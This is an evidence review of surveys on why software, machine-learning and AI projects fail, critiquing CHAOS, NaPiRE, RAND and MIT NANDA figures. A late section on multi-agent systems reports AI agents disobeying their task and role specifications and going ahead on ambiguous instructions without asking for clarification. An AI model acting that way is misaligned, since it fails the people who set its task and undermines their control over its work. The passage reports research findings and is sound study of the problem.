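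A few disasters may result from many ordinary risks occurring together, or from managers who won't stop. *Double Whammy* (2013), a working paper by Budzier and Flyvbjerg, tabulates a survey in which auditors described 579 projects. The 422 that had escalated, meaning that the organisation kept putting money in despite signs of trouble, ran 133% over schedule on average, compared with 22% for the others. Most of the projects had escalated, so this survey can't show how rare such cases are. The consultant E.M. Bennatan surveyed more than 200 organisations and concluded that most let failing projects run their course at great expense, according to ESJ's *Study Finds Quality Improvement Projects Have Lower Failure Rate* (2005).

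Polls like Ali's are badly suited to testing this explanation, because a project that is 10% over budget and one that is 400% over are both recorded as "no". Unclear requirements might contribute little to ordinary overruns but lead to many disasters, or the reverse. To find out, researchers would have to compare the requirements of the worst projects with those of merely late ones.

### Experiments on single tasks

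Random assignment would remove the effects of both hindsight and project size, but software researchers run such experiments on single tasks instead of whole projects. Frattini and colleagues searched 35 journals and conferences for experiments in which people had to use requirements to do something else, such as build a model or estimate effort. They screened 1,446 papers, kept 145, and dropped 22 of those after a closer reading, which left 123. Despite these experiments, they think most research on requirements quality still judges the text against rules of good writing without checking whether breaking the rules does harm.

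Frattini and colleagues use the passive voice as an example. Guides often tell people not to write requirements such as "the invitation must be sent", because this leaves out who sends it. But the researchers say there is little empirical evidence that the passive causes problems for the people who work from such requirements.

A feature that improves requirements in one way may make them worse in another. Ricca and colleagues found that adding mock-ups of the screens made requirements easier to understand. Femmer and colleagues confirmed this but found that the mock-ups also made the requirements harder to maintain. Mock-ups might therefore suit a team that builds the system once better than a team that will revise it for ten years.

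We can learn little from this about why projects fail. A passive verb is a small defect compared with a need that nobody wrote down, and a participant who misreads a requirement for an hour has no colleague to ask and no customer to complain. Real teams have colleagues and customers, which may be why so many of Verner's projects recovered from a poor start. Ali recommends a randomised trial of whole working practices as the next step, though he expects it would have to be much smaller than his poll.

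## The NaPiRE surveys of requirements problems

In 2012 Daniel Méndez Fernández, of the Technical University of Munich, and Stefan Wagner, of the University of Stuttgart, started a series of surveys for much the same reason that Frattini and colleagues later gave, that research on requirements relies on untested advice. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a system must do, writing it down and keeping it up to date. Researchers had proposed many methods for it but knew little about which problems practitioners had. The two called their project NaPiRE, short for "Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering", and planned to repeat the survey every two years with colleagues abroad. The project grew to more than 50 members in 23 countries, according to *Requirements Engineering Practice and Problems in Agile Projects* (2017).

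NaPiRE's founders thought the design of the CHAOS reports was seriously flawed. Unlike Standish, they published their questionnaire and put the anonymised answers in an open repository for other researchers to analyse. In *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) spend more than a page on the limits of their results. They admit that they can't tell how representative their respondents are, and that a survey can only reveal what people perceive.

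NaPiRE asks practitioners which requirements problems trouble them most, and then whether any of those problems is a major cause of project failure, whereas Standish asked executives why projects fail.

### The first run in Germany

Méndez Fernández and Wagner (2016) describe the first run in a separate article, also called *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*. Between November 2012 and January 2013 they invited 105 contacts from joint research and from workshops at their universities. Each contact represented a company or a business unit. Seventy-three started the questionnaire and 58 finished it. The most common job among them was requirements engineer or business analyst.

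The questionnaire listed 21 problems, which the researchers had drawn from their own experience and from earlier studies, including one by Hall and colleagues of requirements problems in twelve software companies. Méndez Fernández and Wagner predicted that 14 of the 21 would turn out to be problems and that seven would not. This was good practice, because the responses could prove them wrong. In the larger survey that followed, nine of the ten most cited problems were among the 14. The other, poor communication within the project team, was one of the seven and came sixth.

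The German questionnaire compared requirements with other kinds of work by asking respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how beneficial an improvement would be in each of five areas. The most common answer was 5 for requirements engineering; 4 for project management, architecture and quality assurance; and 3 for implementation. But many respondents did requirements work for a living, and the question was about the benefits of improvement, not the causes of failure. The researchers found this part the least interesting and dropped it from the second run.

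### 228 organisations in ten countries

The second run took place in 2014 and 2015 in Austria, Brazil, Canada, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Researchers in each country drew up their own list of companies, and only the people they invited could take part. Of the 354 organisations that started the survey, 228 finished it, 74 of them in Brazil. In Sweden only 20 out of 59 finished. Nobody knows why the others stopped, but if people with few requirements problems were more likely to quit, the survey overstates the problems.

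Respondents first rated how far each of the 21 problems applied to their projects, then chose and ranked the five most critical. They described the causes, effects and remedies for each of the five in their own words, and finally marked any they considered a major cause of project failure. The table gives the ten problems respondents chose most often. The last column shows the number of failure marks divided by the number of people who had chosen the problem.

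| Problem | Chose it | Ranked it first | Marked it as a major cause of failure | Failure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 | 34 | 43 | 39% |
| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 | 36 | 45 | 48% |
| Moving targets | 76 | 23 | 39 | 51% |
| Underspecified requirements that are too abstract | 76 | 10 | 28 | 37% |
| Not enough time | 72 | 16 | 24 | 33% |
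| Communication flaws within the team | 62 | 19 | 25 | 40% |
| Stakeholders who confuse requirements with known solutions | 56 | 13 | 10 | 18% |
| Insufficient support by the customer | 45 | 6 | 24 | 53% |
| Inconsistent requirements | 44 | 8 | 15 | 34% |
| Weak access to customer needs or business information | 42 | 7 | 16 | 38% |

Which problem comes out on top depends on the measure. Respondents chose incomplete requirements most often, by a comfortable margin, but only 39% of those who chose them also blamed them for project failure. That share was higher for moving targets (NaPiRE's name for changing requirements, goals and business processes) and for insufficient customer support. Respondents ranked poor communication with the customer first slightly more often than incomplete requirements, and also blamed it for failure slightly more often.

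Most of these differences could be due to chance. Only 45 people chose insufficient customer support, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 67%. The 18% for stakeholders who confuse requirements with solutions is the only share that clearly differs from the others, and projects usually seem to survive that problem.

The failure marks are also respondents' opinions about their projects in general, rather than about any particular one. The summary of the question that Méndez Fernández and colleagues printed doesn't define failure either. This matters most for moving targets, whose most commonly reported effects were running late (27% of the effects) and going over budget (13%). A respondent who thinks of failure as missing the plan will naturally count moving targets as a cause. Neither Verner's comparison nor Ali's poll found a clear link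 between changes during a project and failure. Practitioners may blame changes because they remember the disruption. But moving targets include a customer changing the whole goal of a project, which could easily do more harm than adding a feature.

The ranking depends to some extent on Brazil, which supplied a third of the organisations. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (Kalinowski, Curty and colleagues, 2017) gives the Brazilian figures separately, so those for the other nine countries can be found by subtraction. In Brazil, 32 of 74 organisations chose communication with the customer and 31 chose incomplete requirements. Elsewhere, 78 of 154 chose incomplete requirements and 61 chose communication with the customer. Brazilian organisations were also more likely to choose insufficient customer support (28%, compared with 16% elsewhere). Fewer than 25%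 of them chose moving targets (changing requirements), so at least 58 of the 154 other organisations (38%) must have done so. Changing requirements would therefore have looked more common in a survey with fewer Brazilian organisations.

Méndez Fernández and colleagues also grouped 136 of the organisations by size and by whether they were agile or "plan-driven" (following a plan laid down at the start). Incomplete requirements were among the top three problems in all six groups. This is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to one kind of company, but the group of medium-sized plan-driven companies had only four members, and six problems tied there with two votes each.

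Plan-driven companies of every size complained about moving targets, which the researchers took as support for the agile idea that short cycles help a team cope with change. But among large companies, 17 of 39 agile ones (44%) chose moving targets, compared with 8 of 30 plan-driven ones (27%). The researchers suggested that large companies have longer and more complicated projects, in which new people keep arriving with new ideas. This could explain why large agile companies have the problem, but not why they would have it more often than large plan-driven ones. The groups are small, so the difference may be due to chance.

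### Causes that are also problems

In all, 177 organisations described at least one cause. Their answers were free text, and a team of researchers in Germany and Brazil spent three months sorting the causes into 92 types and the effects into 49. The most common causes were lack of time (42 organisations), inexperienced requirements staff (41), poorly qualified requirements staff (31), flawed communication with the customer (30) and requirements that remained too abstract (29).

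The first three concern scheduling and staffing. If a company gives the requirements work to a beginner and allows two weeks for it, the specification will have gaps, and a survey of requirements problems will record "incomplete requirements". A survey of management problems could record the same project under "unrealistic deadline". Respondents from small companies often blamed their lack of time on bad estimates and invented release dates, and one wrote that "Sales shouldn't give wishful promises". Estimation therefore turns up in the answers even though it isn't one of the 21 listed problems.

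The fourth and fifth most common causes also appear on the list of problems. Communication flaws with the customer are the second most common problem and the fourth most common cause. The problem of underspecified requirements "that are too abstract" reappears as the cause that requirements "remain too abstract". Respondents mainly gave lack of time as a cause of the problem of not having enough time. *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (2016) concentrates on Austrian and Brazilian answers about a single problem, incomplete requirements, and one of the most common causes respondents gave was poorly defined requirements.

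Some of this repetition comes from the form, because a person who has chosen "communication flaws" and must then fill in a box marked "cause" may just restate the problem in other words. But a project's problems can also cause each other in a circle. For example, a team building a meeting scheduler may have too little time to interview the people who will use it. The team misses the need for reminders and has to add them after the first release, which makes it late, so it hurries through the interviews for the next release. Which step gets called the cause depends on where the account starts. Respondents reported each step of such a circle. Time pressure was among the main causes they gave for incomplete requirements, and time overruns and rework were the most common effects.

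Méndez Fernández and colleagues acknowledged that a simple chain from cause to problem to effect couldn't capture how the many factors in a project depend on one another. For the next run, they planned to ask more open questions in the style of the "five whys", in which the interviewer keeps asking why until reaching a more basic cause.

Mafra, Kalinowski and colleagues (2016) had less doubt about the chain. In *Towards Guidelines for Preventing Critical Requirements Engineering Problems*, they used the reported causes and remedies to write advice for each type of company. In their example, which covers the largest group, respondents from 39 large agile organisations gave 13 causes for incomplete requirements, but 12 of these came from one person each. The resulting advice (meet the customer regularly, use a template, appoint a requirements engineer) is sensible enough, but the survey adds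 little support to it. They called the guidelines preliminary.

Kalinowski and colleagues used the Brazilian answers to build a tool that suggests likely causes when a team meets to discuss its mistakes. If the team reports incomplete requirements and suspects that the cause lies with its people, the tool gives a 59% probability that they lacked qualifications. The figure reflects how often Brazilian respondents blamed qualifications, and nobody had checked whether they were right. Staff at Brazil's national development bank and elsewhere liked the tool, which supports using it to start a discussion.

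### What the list leaves out

NaPiRE's main limit as evidence for the popular claim that requirements problems make software projects fail is its list of 21 problems, nearly all of which concern requirements or the customer. A few could count as rival explanations for failure, such as lack of time, unclear responsibilities or too little support from the project lead. The list has no entry for bad estimates, key staff who leave, a supplier that goes bankrupt or technology that doesn't work. Respondents whose projects had failed for such reasons could decline to mark any of their five problems as a major cause, but they couldn't mark the real cause.

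The survey therefore can't show that requirements matter more than estimation, staffing or technology, because it didn't compare them on equal terms. Méndez Fernández and Wagner wanted to know which requirements problems researchers should work on, and a list of requirements problems is the right tool for that. This limitation is a problem only when somebody cites the results to show that requirements are the leading cause of failure.

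The survey has no comparison group either, but its numbers suggest that successful projects often have the same problems. For every problem in the table except moving targets and insufficient customer support, most people who thought it critical did not consider it a major cause of failure.

The same run produced a result that makes it harder to separate incomplete requirements from changing ones. Wagner, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2018), in *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering*, analysed the questions about everyday practice and found that organisations rarely change the specification itself. If the customer's needs change and the document doesn't, a specification that was complete in January will be incomplete by June. One person on that project could honestly choose incomplete requirements from the list of problems, and another could choose changing requirements.

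### The 2018 run and what a computer made of it

The third run, with data from 2018, had 488 respondents, more than twice as many as the second. Most were still in Europe (208) or South America (185), and all but 45 worked in teams of at most 50. The list now had 20 problems.

This run asked respondents to choose five problems they had met in one recent project, which was an improvement on asking about projects in general. Wiesweg, Vogelsang and Mendez (2020) tried to combine the data from the two runs in *Data-driven Risk Management for Requirements Engineering*, but the questions had changed too much, and the researchers had sorted the free-text answers separately each time. The NaPiRE researchers had hoped to observe trends, but these two data sets can't show whether incomplete requirements became more or less common.

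Wiesweg and colleagues used the answers to train Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with probabilities attached, that a computer can use to calculate how likely one thing is when some others are known. They built several versions and tested each on respondents whose answers they had held back. The networks were given the causes and effects that a person had reported and predicted which problems the person had chosen. One version followed the questionnaire, with arrows from causes to problems and from problems to effects. Simpler versions left out that chain. The baseline predicted each problem from how common it was overall, regardless of the project.

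| Model | Share of the reported problems that it found | Share of its predictions that were right | Right answers in a list of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Cause, problem, effect | 31% | 71% | 2.6 |
| Simple | 57% | 82% | 3.0 |
| Simple, plus facts about the project | 73% | 84% | 3.6 |

The first two columns are averages over several cut-offs. The third is derived from the published precision of the model's five most likely answers. The project facts included the team's size, way of working and relationship with the customer.

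The baseline, which lists the five problems that are most common overall, gets about two right for a given project. Knowing something about that project nearly doubles the score. A project manager who reads that incomplete requirements top the ranking therefore learns fairly little about their own project.

The poor result for the chain is harder to interpret. It might mean that the order from cause to problem to effect is wrong, as the circles in the second run suggest. But good prediction doesn't require a correct account of causes, since a falling barometer predicts a storm well without causing it. Wiesweg and colleagues also had to leave rare answers and connections out of the networks to make them run in a reasonable time, and said that other settings might have given different results. They couldn't explain why reversing the arrows often helped.

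They did find that the categories overlapped. "Lack of project management", "poor project management" and "missing project management" counted as three different causes, while "difficulties in project management" counted as an effect. This overlap could make the simple models look better than they are, since it is easy to predict a problem from a cause that means nearly the same thing.

Finally, the researchers tried the tool on a real project with 250 team members. They were helped by a consultant with 20 years of experience who had coached the company through the project. He confirmed seven of the tool's ten most likely causes. He rejected the top one, missing knowledge of the subject area, as well as lack of time, the most common cause in the 2014/15 survey. The seven matches are weaker support for the tool than they seem, because almost any troubled project could be accused of "poor project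 management", a label the consultant himself found too coarse. The researchers also warned that he might have agreed out of politeness.

NaPiRE later served as the model for a survey of machine-learning projects. The 2014/15 run is still the one people cite from the general series for the link between requirements problems and project failure.

### Do separate surveys confirm each other?

Many people who accept the criticisms of the CHAOS reports still defend the reports' list of causes, saying that the exact percentages are unreliable but that other surveys support the list. Burkin argues this in the 2026 revision of his overview. After summarising the work of Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold and of Eveleens and Verhoef, he writes that the finding about requirements and user involvement is still "consistent with later field studies". The two he names are Hall and colleagues' study of twelve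 companies and the NaPiRE survey of 228.

This is a reasonable argument. If two witnesses who have never met describe the same car, the police can be fairly confident about the car even if neither witness has good eyesight. They can be much less confident if the witnesses talked to each other first or were shown only photographs of that car.

The top-ranked problem in a survey that lists only requirements problems is no evidence that requirements are the main cause of failure. Suppose somebody starts out thinking it equally likely that requirements are or aren't the main cause, and that a survey with a fair list of causes would rank a requirements problem first 80% of the time if they are and 40% of the time if they aren't. One such result raises the probability from 50% to 67%, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. A second, independent result raises it to 80%, since 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8.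 But if the second survey lists only requirements problems, one of them will come first whatever the truth is, so the probability stays at 67%, however many people answered.

NaPiRE's list is close to this extreme. The study by Hall and colleagues, as Burkin describes it, also began with requirements problems and found that most of them were organisational rather than technical. That finding is useful, but it doesn't rank requirements problems against other causes of project failure. Neither of Burkin's two sources can confirm that requirements are the leading cause.

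Méndez Fernández and Wagner used the study by Hall and colleagues when they compiled their 21 problems, so the two studies agree partly because one drew on the other. Wagner and colleagues mention a further source, a 2003 handbook of software engineering whose theories include the claim that incomplete, incorrect and volatile requirements are the prime sources of project failure. They say this became part of NaPiRE's analysis of problems, so the popular claim helped shape a survey that people now cite to support it.

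NaPiRE's own runs aren't fully independent of one another either. The first two used the same list of problems, and the researchers invited some of the same Germans to both. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can tell how many took part twice.

Some respondents may also have learned the CHAOS figures from a textbook and repeated them when asked what makes projects fail. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

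In fairness to Burkin, the surveys differ in some of their biases. Standish asked American executives, apparently for stories of failure, whereas NaPiRE asked practitioners in ten countries, many of them working on requirements, and didn't ask for failures. Standish's results may be biased towards failed projects, and NaPiRE's by respondents' professional interest in requirements, but neither bias can explain why both groups complained about incomplete requirements. The surveys therefore support each other on a weaker point, that people in quite different positions regard incomplete requirements and poor contact with users as serious problems.

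Agreement is also easy to find if the categories are loose. Méndez Fernández and colleagues compared their results with a Chinese survey by Liu and colleagues, in which the reasons for failure included tight schedules, missing expertise and reused designs. They concluded that all of the survey's main reasons were related to NaPiRE's main problems and their causes. But NaPiRE has 21 problems and 92 causes, so any reason for failure would probably be related to at least one of them.

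Standish has repeatedly put executive support first or second on its list, but the German SUCCESS study found that success didn't depend on support from management. Méndez Fernández and colleagues thought their own data partly agreed with the German finding, because few respondents complained about a lack of support. If agreement between surveys confirms Standish's ranking of requirements, this disagreement should count against its ranking of executive support, which came from the same executives by the same method. Requirements problems did not always come first in surveys that covered a wide range of causes. PMI's respondents in 2018 put them third, and Whittaker's Canadian respondents mostly blamed planning, the business case and top management.

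Two studies that don't depend on a list of requirements problems support the popular claim better. GAO's auditors blamed inadequate requirements 15 years before Standish published anything, so they can't have picked up the idea from CHAOS, and Verner and colleagues had a comparison group. Both studies have weaknesses, but not the same ones as NaPiRE, so their agreement is stronger evidence than another survey built from the same list would be.

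## Surveys of why machine-learning and AI projects fail

Both founders of NaPiRE later helped run a similar survey about systems with a machine-learning component. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in data, so people don't have to write every rule by hand. A meeting scheduler with such a component might use old calendars to predict who is likely to attend.

Such a program is hard to specify because nobody knows beforehand how accurate its predictions will be. The software researcher Kästner has argued that a trained model is a kind of requirements specification, since it describes, based on data, how the program should behave. On that view, a gap in the data is also a gap in the requirements. If the calendars show who accepted an invitation but not who came, the scheduler will learn to predict acceptances rather than attendance.

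### 188 practitioners in 25 countries

For *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues sent a questionnaire to partner companies and posted it on social media in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They received 276 responses, 188 of them complete. The most common job was data scientist, and only two respondents called themselves requirements engineers.

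When data scientists rated seven stages of a machine-learning project, they put "problem understanding and requirements" first for both relevance and difficulty. This is better evidence than the similar ratings from NaPiRE's first run in Germany, because data scientists have less of a professional interest in requirements than many of NaPiRE's respondents had. However, the stage includes working out what the problem is as well as writing requirements, and a difficult stage doesn't necessarily make projects fail.

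Requirements specialists seldom handled the requirements. Respondents could tick several roles, and 56% ticked the project lead and 55% data scientists, compared with 30% for business analysts and 11% for requirements engineers. Projects most often documented requirements in notebooks (37%), which are interactive documents that data scientists use for code and results. Another 17% of respondents said their projects didn't document requirements at all.

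These percentages are less precise than they look. Alves and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 56.2% to 56.7% for project leads, but even a random sample of 170 people would leave an uncertainty of about seven points either way. They drew 1,000 resamples from the answers and seem to have calculated the uncertainty in the average of those resamples. An interval calculated that way narrows as more resamples are drawn, even if nobody else answers the survey. They also acknowledge that their sample wasn't random.

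For the main question, respondents described in their own words up to three problems they had faced in the requirements stage. This improved on NaPiRE's list of 21 problems because the researchers didn't suggest the answers. The most common of the 262 answers were trouble understanding the problem and the business, and unclear goals and requirements. People also complained about managing expectations, poor communication, customers or experts who weren't available, and lack of time.

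But the question still covered only the requirements stage, and the researchers didn't ask about failure. They cite NaPiRE for the claim that requirements problems are common causes of project failure, and infer that undocumented requirements may be causing problems in machine learning too.

### The Brazilian answers

Alves, Villamizar and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil*, separately analysed the 72 Brazilian respondents from the original 188. Because the two groups overlap, the Brazilian answers can't confirm the first paper's results. The table shows which activities respondents found most difficult when defining requirements. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

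| Activity | All 171 who answered | 71 in Brazil | 100 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing customer expectations | 67% | 72% | 63% |
| Aligning requirements with data | 57% | 54% | 60% |
| Resolving conflicts | 39% | 42% | 36% |
| Managing changing requirements | 36% | 41% | 32% |
| Selecting metrics | 34% | 32% | 35% |
| Eliciting and analysing requirements | 29% | 27% | 31% |

The order is almost the same in both groups, and chance could explain all the differences between them. Changing requirements came fourth overall, well behind customers' expectations. That fits with customers wanting more than the data can support, although the question was about difficulty, not harm.

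The Brazilian paper also pairs eight of NaPiRE's ten most cited problems with problems from the machine-learning survey, and presents this as a sign of a strong relationship. Some of the pairs are close, such as "incomplete and/or hidden requirements" and "incomplete/incorrect requirements". Others are less convincing. The paper matches moving targets with "unclear goals", but a clear goal can also change. It matches "lack of analytical thinking" with stakeholders confusing requirements with known solutions, but the first problem is much broader than the second.

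The researchers had used NaPiRE's results to design the survey, and some of them had worked on both projects, so some resemblance was likely. Alves and colleagues suggest that similar problems may have similar solutions, but they add that this would need testing.

### What RAND's interviewees blamed

The most quoted study of why AI projects fail is *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in 2024 by RAND, an American policy research institute. The researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers who had built AI models in industry or at universities. They asked open questions and published the interview templates.

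About 84% of the interviewees named failures of leadership as the primary cause, ahead of poor data, weak infrastructure, immature technology and engineers who chase new techniques for their own sake. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most of the interviewees weren't managers, which may have skewed the result.

Much of what RAND calls leadership would count as a requirements problem in another survey. According to ITPro's account of the findings, leaders lack technical knowledge and data scientists lack business context, so teams build models that are close to what is needed but still useless. RAND also advised leaders to commit each team to a specific problem for at least a year, which suggests that some leaders kept changing their minds. NaPiRE might have recorded the gaps in knowledge as incomplete requirements and the changes of mind as moving targets.

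Kahn (2022), in *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, describes a misunderstood problem of this kind. Arijit Sengupta, who runs a company that sells AI software, told him about systems that predict which sales prospects will become customers. Such a system can score well by picking only the safest prospects. If a company keeps retraining it on the few who buy, the pool of customers shrinks until the business can't survive. The system does what its makers specified, but the company needed revenue. Sengupta sells a remedy for this, and he gave no figures for how often it happens.

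Like the 1994 CHAOS survey, RAND's study collected general opinions and had no comparison group.

### Where "more than 80%" comes from

RAND's researchers took their AI project failure rate of more than 80% from earlier estimates rather than measuring it themselves. ITPro makes this clear, but Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presents the figure as RAND's own finding.

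One possible source is Kahn, who wrote that business leaders in "a slew of recent surveys" had put the failure rate between 83% and 92%. He didn't name the surveys or define failure, and the article was largely about Sengupta's company. If the number came from his article, nobody can check it without finding the surveys.

RAND also repeated the claim that AI projects fail at twice the rate of other IT projects, which would put the failure rate for other projects at about 40%. Standish's figures for 2015 were 19% for failed projects alone and 71% if challenged ones count as failures, so neither matches that rate.

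Older figures have a similar history. The Brazilian paper by Alves and colleagues states that 87% of machine-learning projects never reach production, and credits the research firm Gartner. Thinkpieces' *Confronting the tension between executive pressure for AI integration timelines*, an online compilation of AI statistics, traces the number to a 2017 guest article that gave no source for its claim that only 13% of data and analytics projects reach completion. An IBM executive repeated the claim at a conference in 2019, and a news site then restated it as the 87% figure. The compilation also traces another popular figure, that 85% of AI projects fail, to a Gartner prediction about projects that would deliver "erroneous outcomes".

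RAND's 84% was soon misreported, as Standish's 12% for incomplete requirements had been. Vyborov (2025), in *Why 84% of AI projects fail*, writes that "84% of AI implementation failures are leadership-driven", but RAND's figure was the share of people who blamed leadership, not the share of failures that leaders caused. The title also wrongly presents 84% as the share of AI projects that fail.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

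In July 2025, MIT's NANDA project released *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report on generative AI in business. NANDA works on AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks in several steps. A Fortune article (2025) spread the report's most striking number, that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Within days it had "spooked the stock market" (Kahn, 2025, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*), and many technology shares fell sharply.

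The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, collected survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI initiatives that companies had made public. Fortune gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees. The main results come from a chart of how far organisations had got with two types of tool:

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Implemented, as a share of piloted |
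|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The 95% is every organisation outside the 5% in the lower row, including the 80% that had never piloted a custom tool and so had no pilot that could fail. As the podcast host Wiblin (2026) pointed out, a quarter of those that did run a pilot succeeded. Challapally and colleagues made the same mistake as the journalists when they referred to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". Elsewhere they say that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return". That contradicts the upper row, which shows that 40% of organisations had successfully implemented general-purpose tools, unless those tools brought a return to only a few of them.

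The figure of a quarter is also unreliable. If the chart is based on the 52 interviews, 5% is two or three organisations and 20% is about ten. With three successes out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%, even if the sample were random. The researchers warn that sample sizes varied and that the figures are only "directionally accurate".

They counted a custom tool as a success if users or executives had said it caused a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. Wiblin considers this an extremely high bar. It may be, but the definition is too vague to tell. An enthusiastic user might call ten minutes saved a day a marked effect, while a finance director might want to see the effect in the accounts. The definition at least doesn't depend on a forecast, as Standish's old one did.

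Two other claims in the NANDA report are hard to reconcile with its chart: that tools from outside partners succeed twice as often as tools companies build themselves, and that internal builds fail twice as often. Both can be true only if outside tools succeed two-thirds of the time and internal ones one-third. Any mix of the two would then have a success rate of at least one-third, which rules out both 25% and 5%. The report may use a different measure of success for this comparison.

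The evidence on causes comes from separate ratings, in which executives and users scored how often they met various barriers on a scale from 1 to 10. Unwillingness to adopt new tools scored highest, followed by concerns about the quality of the model's output. The other barriers in the chart are poor user experience, lack of executive sponsorship and difficult change management. The chart doesn't include requirements problems. NaPiRE has the opposite limitation, because it covers only requirements problems.

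Some of the answers could still conceal requirements problems. A corporate lawyer told the researchers that her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she used ChatGPT for drafting because the tool's summaries were rigid. She might appear on the chart as a user unwilling to adopt a new tool, when perhaps nobody had asked the lawyers what they needed to adjust.

Challapally and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a "learning gap", meaning that most AI tools don't remember feedback or adapt to the work. According to Wiblin, all four were developing or selling the kind of agent technology they recommend as the solution, and they didn't disclose this as a conflict of interest. Leffingwell, by contrast, used somebody else's survey to sell requirements software. Wiblin also says that reporters couldn't download the report directly when the story broke, because the link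 led to a request form.

### Larger surveys, and one comparison

In January 2026 the accounting firm PwC published a much bigger survey of companies' experience with AI. According to Thinkpieces, it covered 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries, and 56% said that AI had brought them neither higher revenue nor lower costs. That leaves 44% who didn't say this, far more than the NANDA report's 5%. But the two surveys asked different questions, and chief executives may be too generous about their own investments.

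The same compilation cites a 2025 S&P Global survey of 1,006 IT and business professionals. In it, 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. It is easier to agree on whether a project was abandoned or cancelled than on whether it failed. But companies often run a cheap trial to find out whether an idea works, and abandoning it when it doesn't is sensible.

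Large samples avoid the problem of relying on two or three successful organisations, but neither of these results shows why a project failed. The compilation also repeats Fortune's incorrect sample sizes for the NANDA report, so its other figures need checking against the original surveys.

One comparison that bears on requirements comes from Pertama Partners, a consultancy, which reported in February 2026 that AI projects with clear measures of success before approval succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 12% for the others. The CHAOS survey lacked this kind of comparison. The result may be partly circular, because it is hard to show that a project succeeded without a measure of success. Pertama combined other firms' research with data on about 2,400 company initiatives, and some of the figures may come from its own clients. It also found a larger gap for lasting executive sponsorship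 (68% against 11%), and well-sponsored projects probably tend to have clear measures too.

### Reading the records of failed tasks

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents, each running on a language model, divide a task among themselves. For example, one agent might write a program while another tests it. These systems record every message and action in a trace, so the researchers could see what happened without using opinion surveys, which rely on people's memory.

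In the first version of the study by Cemri and colleagues, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises, experts read the records of five systems working on 150 tasks and identified 14 types of failure. The later version covers 1,642 traces from seven systems, and a language model did the labelling, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes. Cemri and colleagues sorted the 14 types into three groups, which they first called specification issues, misalignment between agents, and problems with checking or ending the task.

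The first group of failures doesn't support the popular claim about requirements, even though its label sounds as if it does. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists four of the failures in this group: an agent disobeys the task specification, disobeys its role, repeats steps it has already done, or loses the history of the conversation. In the first two cases, the specification exists and the agent doesn't follow it. We wouldn't call requirements incomplete because a programmer ignored the line about private calendars in the scheduler's specification. Later versions of the taxonomy give the group a better name, "system design issues".

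*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives figures for the groups in a study that applied the taxonomy to its own agents' records, so they aren't necessarily the shares in the data of Cemri and colleagues:

| Group or type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| System design issues (formerly specification issues) | 44.2% |
| – of which disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| – of which disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
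| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% |
| – of which failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Problems with checking the task | 23.5% |

Only 13.3 of the 44.2 percentage points involve disobeying a specification. The failure that most resembles incomplete requirements, in which an agent proceeds on ambiguous instructions without asking for clarification, is in a different group and made up 6.8% of failures. Some disobedience may also come from unclear instructions, which would raise the share of failures due to bad specifications, but citing 44.2% as that share overstates it several times over.

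One task can contain several failures, and the three main shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of the labelled failures rather than of the failed tasks. A person or a language model has to use judgment to decide whether an agent "derailed" or "disobeyed". Other researchers can read the same trace and disagree with the label, but they could not check an executive's answer to Standish this way.

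Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix the failures by defining the agents' roles more precisely and changing how the agents worked together, but found that these measures alone weren't enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models won't be enough either, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. Their traces come from models of 2025 or earlier, so the prediction needs testing on newer ones. Still, changing the specification and running the task again tests cause more directly than any of the surveys, and costs very little to repeat with software agents.

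## What the surveys can and cannot say about AI specifications

Some AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The popular claim that software projects fail because of requirements problems seems to be a warning for anyone who writes such a behaviour specification. Software teams rarely write down everything that people need from a program. People who write down an AI system's goals or rules will presumably leave things out too, and anyone who then checks the system against the document will overlook whatever is missing from it.

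This argument depends on four claims, and the project surveys provide evidence on only two of them.

| Claim | Evidence from the project surveys |
|---|---|
| Software requirements are often incomplete | Practitioners in many countries report it |
| Incomplete requirements make software projects fail | Many respondents believe it, and comparisons with successful projects give it some support |
| Behaviour specifications are incomplete in the same way | None |
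| The gaps lead AI systems to do harm | None |

Surveys of AI projects don't fill the last two rows, since they asked why projects disappointed companies, not how the finished systems behaved.

### Who argues this in print

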